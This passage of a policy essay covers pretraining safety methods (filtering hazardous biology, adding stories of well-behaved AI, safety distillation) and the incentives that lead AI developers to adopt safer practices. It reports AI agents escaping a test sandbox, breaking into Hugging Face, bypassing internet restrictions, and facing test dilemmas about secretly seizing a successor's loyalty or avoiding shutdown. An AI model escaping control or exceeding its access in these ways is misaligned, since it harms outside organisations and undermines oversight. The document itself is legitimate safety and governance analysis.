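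SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens and SafeLM probably on far fewer, so much of the gap between them may come from less training rather than from the safety method. The comparison by Maini and colleagues is therefore a better guide to how the method itself affects performance. The comparison by Shang and colleagues is closer to the choice users face today, and anyone who needs a capable small model would choose SmolLM2.

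### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Filtering out dangerous knowledge has a narrower aim than teaching a model how to behave. It is particularly useful for models with published weights, because anyone can retrain them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology texts out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first used software to search each document for terms on a list of suspicious words, and more than 91 percent of the documents passed. They could then remove all the rest or use a small classifier to select which ones to remove. For the main stage of pretraining they removed all of them, about 8 percent of the documents. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, repeating some of the remaining text to make up for what they had taken out.

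The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of hazardous biology, and they showed no overall loss in subjects unrelated to biology. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge through further training, they resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training defences. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information in the prompt. One of the post-training methods helped to prevent this. The two kinds of defence worked best together, but they still did not withstand every attack.

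Filtering takes fairly little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier needed less than 1 percent as much as training the model. The share may be larger when measured in hardware time. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, and a later team estimated that training a model of this size takes about 20,000 chip-hours. But the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be a much smaller share of the total for a leading model.

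The larger drawback is the loss of useful knowledge. A list of words like "pathogen" catches vaccine research as well as weapons research, and a medical company might want a model trained on both. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for models that run on the developer's own computers. The developer could keep the sensitive documents in a separate database that the model can use only in conversations with trusted users.

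The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous biology test. They needed the experiment to learn that a method that sounded safer could make things worse.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Language models are pretrained on a lot of text about AI, including novels about computers that kill people and research papers about deceptive AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave badly when it is told that it is an AI assistant.

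The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to help write 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and give it two options. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the goals its developers chose or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option always has some appeal, such as letting the AI avoid being shut down.

Other AI models then wrote millions of stories, news reports and research papers for 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. Each document showed an AI behaving either well or badly in a similar situation. The researchers added one kind of document or the other to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, where these documents made up about 1 percent of the text. They wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so that they could test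 whether the training also affected answers to those questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option after pretraining.

| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

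Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, which agrees with the SafeLM results. The benefit also persisted after post-training. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option on 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

This is a large effect, but it does not show that pretraining is the best stage at which to create it. The added documents were about deception and the pursuit of power, while the post-training data dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for toxic text. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates the comparison. Post-training with examples of the same dilemmas might have had as large an effect. The test is also simple, and a model that picks the honest option in it might still act differently in a long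 task with real tools. Models this small cannot do such tasks well enough to check.

Some of the results are hard to explain. After post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Each version of the model came from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the results vary between runs.

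### The safety tax

Tice and colleagues measure a method's safety tax by how complicated it is to introduce and how much ability the model loses. They argue that their method's tax is low on both measures. Developers can add the documents to their existing data without changing the training algorithm or the model's design, and average performance on seven tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Losses on some tests were larger than the average. On a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, the ordinary model got 66 percent right, and the model that had the new documents throughout training got 55. Guessing would get 50, so the second model's advantage over chance was less than a third as large. Models that received the documents only near the end of training lost less on that test, but their scores on a broad knowledge exam fell from 53 to 47 percent. Losses like these would worry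 a company that uses test results to sell its models.

Part of the tax may come from path dependence. The researchers took most of their ordinary text from DCLM, a collection whose makers had tuned it to do well on several of the same tests. Almost any addition to a mixture tuned this way is likely to lower the scores at first. Retuning the mixture with the new documents included might recover some of the loss, but nobody has shown this yet.

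Introducing the method can take very little compute. Training one of these models from scratch took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours. The team also tried adding the documents in a short extra stage at the end, with 1 billion tokens after the usual 550 billion. At the same rate, this stage would take about 36 chip-hours, plus the work of writing the documents. After post-training, these models chose the bad option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for models that had the documents from the beginning. If this holds for larger models, developers could get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining.

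### Moving safety from one model to another

Shang and colleagues looked for another way to avoid repeating pretraining, using SafeLM as a teacher for an ordinary model, the student. The student writes an answer to a prompt about a harmful subject. At each word of the answer, the teacher computes how likely each possible next word is, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student is also trained on ordinary conversations so that it keeps its other abilities.

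They started with SmolLM2 as the student and then, as before, trained each model further on mathematics.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded afterwards | Average on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.8% | 27% |
| SmolLM2 with post-training only | 14.2% | 48% |
| SmolLM2 taught by SafeLM | 5.2% | 48% |

The student got much of the teacher's safety without its poor test results. Having the student write the answers itself mattered. When it learned from SafeLM's answers instead, 15.5 percent of harmful requests succeeded, slightly more than with post-training alone. This is probably because SafeLM's answers didn't contain the student's mistakes, and so gave no examples of how to recover from them.

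The benefit was smaller for student models from a different family. With Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of successful requests fell from 16.7 to 11.9 percent. The benefit disappeared when the later training included a lot of harmful material. Even so, firms that buy models and cannot change how the supplier pretrained them could use the method to gain pretraining safety, provided they have the weights. One group could train a safe teacher for others to reuse.

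Shang and colleagues also used a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues as a teacher, and Tice and colleagues used an unfiltered model from the same project as their baseline. Researchers in pretraining safety are therefore starting to build the kind of shared models and data that made post-training easier.

### What developers have adopted

Some developers have already used these methods. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google added markers to part of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model, with good results for toxicity. Google released that model in May 2023, three months after their paper appeared.

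OpenAI has filtered hazardous text from pretraining data since at least 2024. According to its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, it removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. In the same month, Anthropic published an experiment in which it filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third without noticeably harming its other abilities. Anthropic's experiment is weaker evidence of adoption than OpenAI's model card, which describes a released product.

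Anthropic also appears to use something close to the method of Tice and colleagues. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes a stage in which the model still predicts whole documents, as in pretraining, but the documents are synthetic and include stories about Claude. Anthropic counts this stage as post-training, so the line between pretraining and post-training is partly a matter of naming. The constitution does not specify how many documents are used or how they affect Claude's behaviour.

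Developers rarely disclose how they filter their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. A company may have good reason not to publish a list of the most dangerous documents on the internet. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer filters thoroughly or removes only a few obvious websites, and a developer that says nothing may be filtering too.

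### Is this harmful lock-in?

The four-part test first requires evidence that a practice is safer. For filtering, that evidence is fairly good, since the filtered models knew less about hazardous biology and were harder to retrain. The evidence for adding documents about well-behaved AI is promising but weaker, because the researchers measured hypothetical choices and did not compare the method with equally well-targeted post-training.

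All these experiments used small models. Training a model like those of O'Brien and colleagues takes an estimated 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 440 times less than the European Commission's figure of 10²⁵ for the most capable models. A larger model might infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data, or it might learn even more from good examples. A developer that waits for a larger test before changing its main training run is being cautious, but the leading developers are the ones who could most easily run that test.

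The methods are available, since most of the teams published data, models or code. No law appears to forbid filtering, and no standard or certificate appears to favour models trained on unfiltered data. There also appears to be no certificate for any of the pretraining methods, so developers get no official credit for using them.

Whether filtering is worth its cost depends heavily on timing. Suppose a pretraining run costs $200 million, filtering adds $2 million, and a filtered model would prevent $50 million of harm a year. If the developer learns about filtering just after finishing a run, repeating it with the filter would cost about $202 million. If the next run is a year away, waiting allows $50 million of harm but saves $200 million, so even a developer that cared only about the public would wait. But when the next run begins, leaving out the filter would save only $2 million and allow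 $50 million of harm a year. The fixed schedule of pretraining therefore explains a delay of perhaps a year, but not why a developer would leave filtering out of one new model after another.

The schedule is an even weaker excuse for leaving out documents about well-behaved AI, since developers can add them in a short stage at the end. Some may have done so without announcing it. Tice and colleagues published their results only in January 2026, so it is too early to say that other developers have been slow to act on them.

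The barriers that could produce lock-in are plausible but mostly undocumented. Companies have large post-training teams, which may prefer to solve problems with the tools they know. Pretraining teams may resist any change that lowers their test scores. A problem with evaluation is better documented. Post-trained models can look equally safe at release even if one of them will lose its safety much sooner. If customers and auditors test only the finished model, a developer that pays for more durable safety cannot demonstrate the benefit. Testers could largely correct this by giving each model a small amount of harmless extra training and then testing it again.

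Lock-in is also less likely because pretraining methods complement post-training. Unlike an airport choosing between fuels that cannot mix, a developer can filter its data and still use all its post-training tools, staff and tests. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall protection by combining filtering with post-training methods. Developers can therefore try pretraining methods one at a time, and their large investment in post-training is not much of a reason to refuse them. A developer can also start without waiting for its rivals, although losing even a few points on standard tests may matter when it competes with them.

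Filtering does not look like a case of harmful lock-in, because at least one leading developer has used it in released models and no outside barrier seems to stop the others. Adding documents about well-behaved AI may be a neglected improvement, but so far the small scale of the experiments, the loss of model ability and developers' secrecy explain its uncertain adoption better than lock-in does. That judgement would change if a test on a large model showed a clear safety gain with few drawbacks, and developers still left the method out of their next models because it earned no credit in buyers' tests.

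## What makes developers adopt safer practices

Developers seem free to add documents about well-behaved AI to their training data, but nothing requires them to. Firms in older industries have often been in the same position with a safer practice. They usually adopted it when it paid for itself, a law required it, courts punished firms without it, insurers or buyers insisted on it, an accident made the old practice look more expensive, or competitors changed together. Each of these conditions removes a different barrier, so what worked for hospitals or railways may have little effect on AI developers.

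### When the safer practice pays for itself

Firms adopt a safer practice most readily when customers would want it for reasons other than safety, which is how learning from human feedback spread. If a practice improves the product by more than it costs, the safety tax is no obstacle, and a developer gains even if no rival adopts the practice.

But the developer then has a reason to adopt safer practices only to the extent that customers notice them. If a method's only benefit is less harm to people who aren't customers, its adoption depends on one of the other conditions.

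### Safer needles in American hospitals

In the late 1990s, American hospital workers injured themselves with needles and other sharp instruments about 385,000 times a year, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some caught HIV or hepatitis from patients' blood. Manufacturers already sold syringes with needles that retracted or were shielded after use, but these cost more than ordinary syringes. Hospitals paid for them, while much of the benefit went to nurses.

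Purchasing contracts were another barrier. Many hospitals bought through large purchasing groups, whose discounts could depend on buying nearly all of a product from one supplier. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on syringes and gets 5 percent off if at least 90 percent of them come from one company. If it spent $200,000 of that on a newcomer's safer syringes, it would lose the discount on the other $800,000. That discount is worth $40,000, so the safer syringes would in effect cost 20 percent more than their price.

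Retractable Technologies, a small Texas company whose syringe pulls the needle back into the barrel, sued two purchasing groups and two large manufacturers, claiming that contracts like this one had kept its syringes out of hospitals. All four settled, so no court decided whether the contracts had broken the law. Becton Dickinson, the largest syringe maker, paid $100 million in 2004.

The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000 made OSHA change its rules. From 2001, hospitals had to use safer devices where suitable ones were on sale, consult the staff who used them, keep a log of injuries and review the market every year. Because the rules required this yearly review and named no particular device, they did not tie hospitals to the best syringe of 2001. A certificate for one approved version of a product tends to tie users to that version.

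Phillips, Conaway and Jagger reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 that injuries at 85 hospitals had been tending to rise before the federal needle law, fell by about 38 percent in 2001, when its rules took effect, and stayed well below the earlier level through 2005. The study had no comparison group of hospitals outside the law, and some states had already passed their own needle laws, so the federal law may not explain the whole drop. But it is hard to think of another reason for such a sudden fall that year.

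The act removed the cost barrier by making every hospital pay for safer devices. It did less to reduce hospitals' dependence on their suppliers, because the large manufacturers also sold safety devices and hospitals could comply without switching. A similar law for AI would need a safer practice that inspectors could recognise as easily as a shielded needle.

### The tugs without radios

Courts can also hold a firm liable for lacking a safeguard that no law requires. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, and four other tugs that received the warnings took shelter. The only radios on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* belonged to the captains and did not work properly.

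In 1932 the appeals court judge Learned Hand held the tugs unseaworthy, even though only one company routinely supplied its tugs with radios. He rejected the argument that the tugs' owner had done what most owners did. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

The T.J. Hooper case is better evidence about the law than about how fast tug owners adopted radios. The trial judge found that almost all tugs already carried radios, because so many captains brought their own. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand counted only the sets that owners supplied.

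In a 1947 case, Hand put the reasoning into a formula. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost it less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If a $2 million safeguard would remove a 5 percent chance of a $100 million loss, leaving it out is negligent, because the expected loss is $5 million. Liability on these terms makes the firm count other people's losses as its own, and the firm can no longer excuse itself on the grounds that nobody else has adopted the safeguard.

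Fear of lawsuits can also keep an old practice in place. Airport fuel sellers avoided G100UL partly because a court might ask why they had sold a fuel without a consensus standard. Liability favours a safer method only if a court can be persuaded that it is safer, and for most AI training methods there is still little evidence of this.

### Insurers and buyers

In the late nineteenth century, New England's factory mutuals, insurance companies owned by the mill owners they insured, promoted automatic sprinklers. They inspected mills and charged less to insure well-protected ones. A sprinkler that saved a mill also saved money for every other member, and the lower premium returned some of that saving to the owner who had paid for the sprinkler.

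This removes the mismatch between who pays for safety and who benefits, but only for losses the policy covers. The same limit applies to AIUC's insurance for AI agents.

Large buyers can do the same by refusing to buy products that lack the safeguard. They need a way to check for it, which is easy for a sprinkler and difficult for a training method.

### After an accident

An accident can lead a firm to buy a safeguard it had rejected, even if the safeguard is no better or cheaper than before. Suppose a firm thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected cost is $1 million a year, so the firm will not pay $5 million a year to prevent the accident. If an accident elsewhere persuades the firm that the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost rises to $10 million a year and the safeguard is worth buying.

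The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 ruined a reactor and cost about $1 billion to clean up. Before the end of the year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and tells them where they fall short. They did this because they knew that another accident at any one company could turn the public against all of them.

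### Changing together

Most railways in the American South once used a track gauge of five feet, about three inches wider than the gauge in the North. Workers had to move goods between trains or change the wheels where the two systems met. No southern company could narrow its track alone without cutting itself off from its southern neighbours. In 1886 the companies agreed on a date, and over about two days their workers moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track.

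This is the simplest kind of lock-in, and agreeing on a date to switch was enough to end it. Nobody had to enforce the new gauge afterwards, because a company that went back to the old one would only have hurt itself.

Unlike AI developers, most of the nuclear utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful one.

### Why a race is harder to escape

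Competition is the main rival explanation to lock-in. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out its logic in a mathematical model, *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner is the team with the highest score:

score = capability − safety

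The winner's safety level then determines the chance of a disaster for everyone. At a level of 0.7, the chance is 30 percent. A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. With an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to that team, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, so overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is more than *d*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore *d*/*e*.

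| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |

An agreement to be safer is unstable when each side can gain by secretly breaking it. Suppose two equal teams with an enmity of 0.5 both promise a safety level of 0.8. Each has an even chance of winning, and gets 0.8 if it wins and 0.4 if it loses, for an average of 0.6. If one team secretly drops its safety level to 0.79, it is certain to win and gets 0.79. The other team has the same incentive, and each cut in safety encourages another. The southern railways had no such incentive to break their agreement once they had moved their rails.

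If lock-in is the only thing keeping developers from safer practices, a joint switch solves the problem permanently. But when developers are racing, like the ten who could win business from each other, the switch lasts only if someone enforces it.

Secrecy can keep firms in a lock-in waiting for each other, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that racing teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, and that more teams and more enmity between them generally raise the danger too. Developers might therefore do well to be open about their safety methods but say less about how powerful their next model is.

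The model has one winner and one disaster, both at the end of the race, and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Real developers sell a series of AI models and can face consequences for an accident long before anyone wins. The model also treats safety only as a competitive disadvantage, which it was not for InstructGPT. It explains why a careful company might cut back on safety, but the percentages in the table are not forecasts.

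### Drifting into risk

A company can also lose a safer practice without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and breaking it gradually becomes normal. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to this.

The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

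The shuttle's 24 previous safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would still be about a 62 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Someone who initially thought risks of 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000 were equally likely should have been only 61 percent confident in the lower figure after those flights.

Barkett and colleagues identify three other causes of drift besides this false assurance. Under deadline pressure, people who urge caution have to prove that something is unsafe, when others should have to prove that it is safe. Large organisations keep information in separate departments, so a warning may never reach the person who could act on it. Outside inspectors gradually come to trust the firms they inspect, as the FAA trusted Boeing. Barkett and colleagues' remedies include safety staff whom managers facing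 a deadline cannot overrule, and evaluators who do not depend on the developer for money or access.

Drift differs from both lock-in and a race. It would not be fixed if all developers changed their practices together, and it could happen even in a monopoly. Barkett and colleagues support the argument with three cases that all ended in disaster. They acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. Many organisations may cut the same corners for decades without an accident, or notice and stop.

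The comparison with AI is also imperfect. An engineer can measure the damage to a rubber seal, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies employ many people to study these risks, which NASA and Boeing did to a lesser extent. Most importantly, the same events can indicate either drift or learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or after a competitor's progress, which would suggest drift.

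### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

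The new rule closely resembles the race model, in which a developer can take precautions in proportion to its lead. By the test Barkett and colleagues propose, it also looks more like drift than learning, because the reason for it was competition rather than a discovery that pausing was unnecessary. One revision is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic's argument may be correct. The race model itself implies that a careful team that stops lets someone else win the race.

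Certification played no apparent part in the change. Switching costs in the usual sense did not either, because Anthropic was giving up a safeguard it had already promised.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

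OpenAI called the attack a warning shot. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company said it was strengthening its controls on agents, isolating its test environments better and investing more in ways to intervene quickly.

In August OpenAI also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. In September another agent got past internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools, and it shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

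Anthropic also had accidents, and in July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic paused this training six months after dropping its general pledge, even though OpenAI and others were close behind or ahead of it.

These pauses were actual changes in practice, and they delayed both companies in a close race. A simple race model would not predict them. The most likely reason for them is that the accidents made it look riskier to carry on, since another attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and damage to the companies' own systems. But OpenAI was also under other pressure. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its own safety policy, and it paused internal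 work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It might have done that even without the July attack.

Continued use of the stronger sandboxes and monitoring would matter more than a temporary pause, because it would be a lasting change in method. Outsiders have confirmed little of this so far.

### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the contracts

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify whether the companies kept their safety commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic committed to this, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

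On November 16 OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and the assessors and journalists have since published some of the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they may interview |
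| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal computations during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with access to approved models, documents and researchers |

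This is considerably less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. That would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

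Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The objection is strongest for Goodfire, whose work includes helping OpenAI debug its models, and weaker for Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

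These terms still look better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. It also reports that the researchers could not reveal what OpenAI had removed. The comparison is rough because each organisation negotiated its own terms.

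By late November, it was established practice for outside assessors to work inside OpenAI, but the employee-like access they had been promised was not yet in place. Business Standard noted that month that most safety testing still took place within the companies. The assessors' contracts run for weeks or months, so OpenAI can let them expire.

Even an assessor with full access can only report what it finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to define what counts as a failure and make the company fix it. In the race model's terms, assessors could catch a developer that secretly lowers its safety level, but nobody has yet agreed on a penalty.

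### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the four assessors. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. The office also claims that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

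IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. The owner of the *T. J. Hooper* made a similar defence, and Hand answered that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt precautions. California claims that OpenAI misled people about its safety precautions, engaged in other unlawful or unfair practices, and created a public nuisance. It is not suing for negligence, so Hand's reasoning may influence the court without deciding the case.

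The fines alone might not change OpenAI's behaviour. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer who was misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking a court order to change how the company works. The order could matter most, because it would turn some of OpenAI's voluntary safeguards into legal duties.

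The claim about misleading statements could also lead developers to promise less, because a company that promised careful testing is easier to sue than one that promised nothing.

### What caused the changes at OpenAI

The lawsuit probably did not prompt the assessors' contracts. Although both became public on the same day, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated November 13, three days before the state sued. The threat of legal action could still have contributed, since California had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October.

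OpenAI was already using outside testing before the Hugging Face attack. It had described its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and published advice in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026. The METR and Redwood pilot began on July 21, one day after OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. A company would struggle to arrange such access in a day, so OpenAI had probably already planned the pilot. The attack may have made the later assessments longer and more public.

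OpenAI said that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, but OpenAI did not say that. Altman had made his promise more than two weeks before the accord, in response to a competitor.

That exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI is the clearest sign of competitors trying to move together. OpenAI also backed a proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers of the most advanced models to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. In a race, a company that will pay for evaluators anyway would like its rivals to pay for them too. If developers had only been waiting for each other, a shared announcement would have been enough, and they would have had little need for a law or outside checks.

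Their international agreement is weaker. In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Companies that keep these commitments could fall behind competitors that did not sign.

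The accident, the threat of legal action, political pressure and the rivals' promises all came within about four months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. What OpenAI does when the first contracts end will be more informative. If it renews them on broader terms after public attention has moved on, fear of another scandal will seem a less important motive, and the assessors' usefulness to OpenAI a more important one. If it lets them lapse while rivals carry on without assessors, competition will be the more likely reason.
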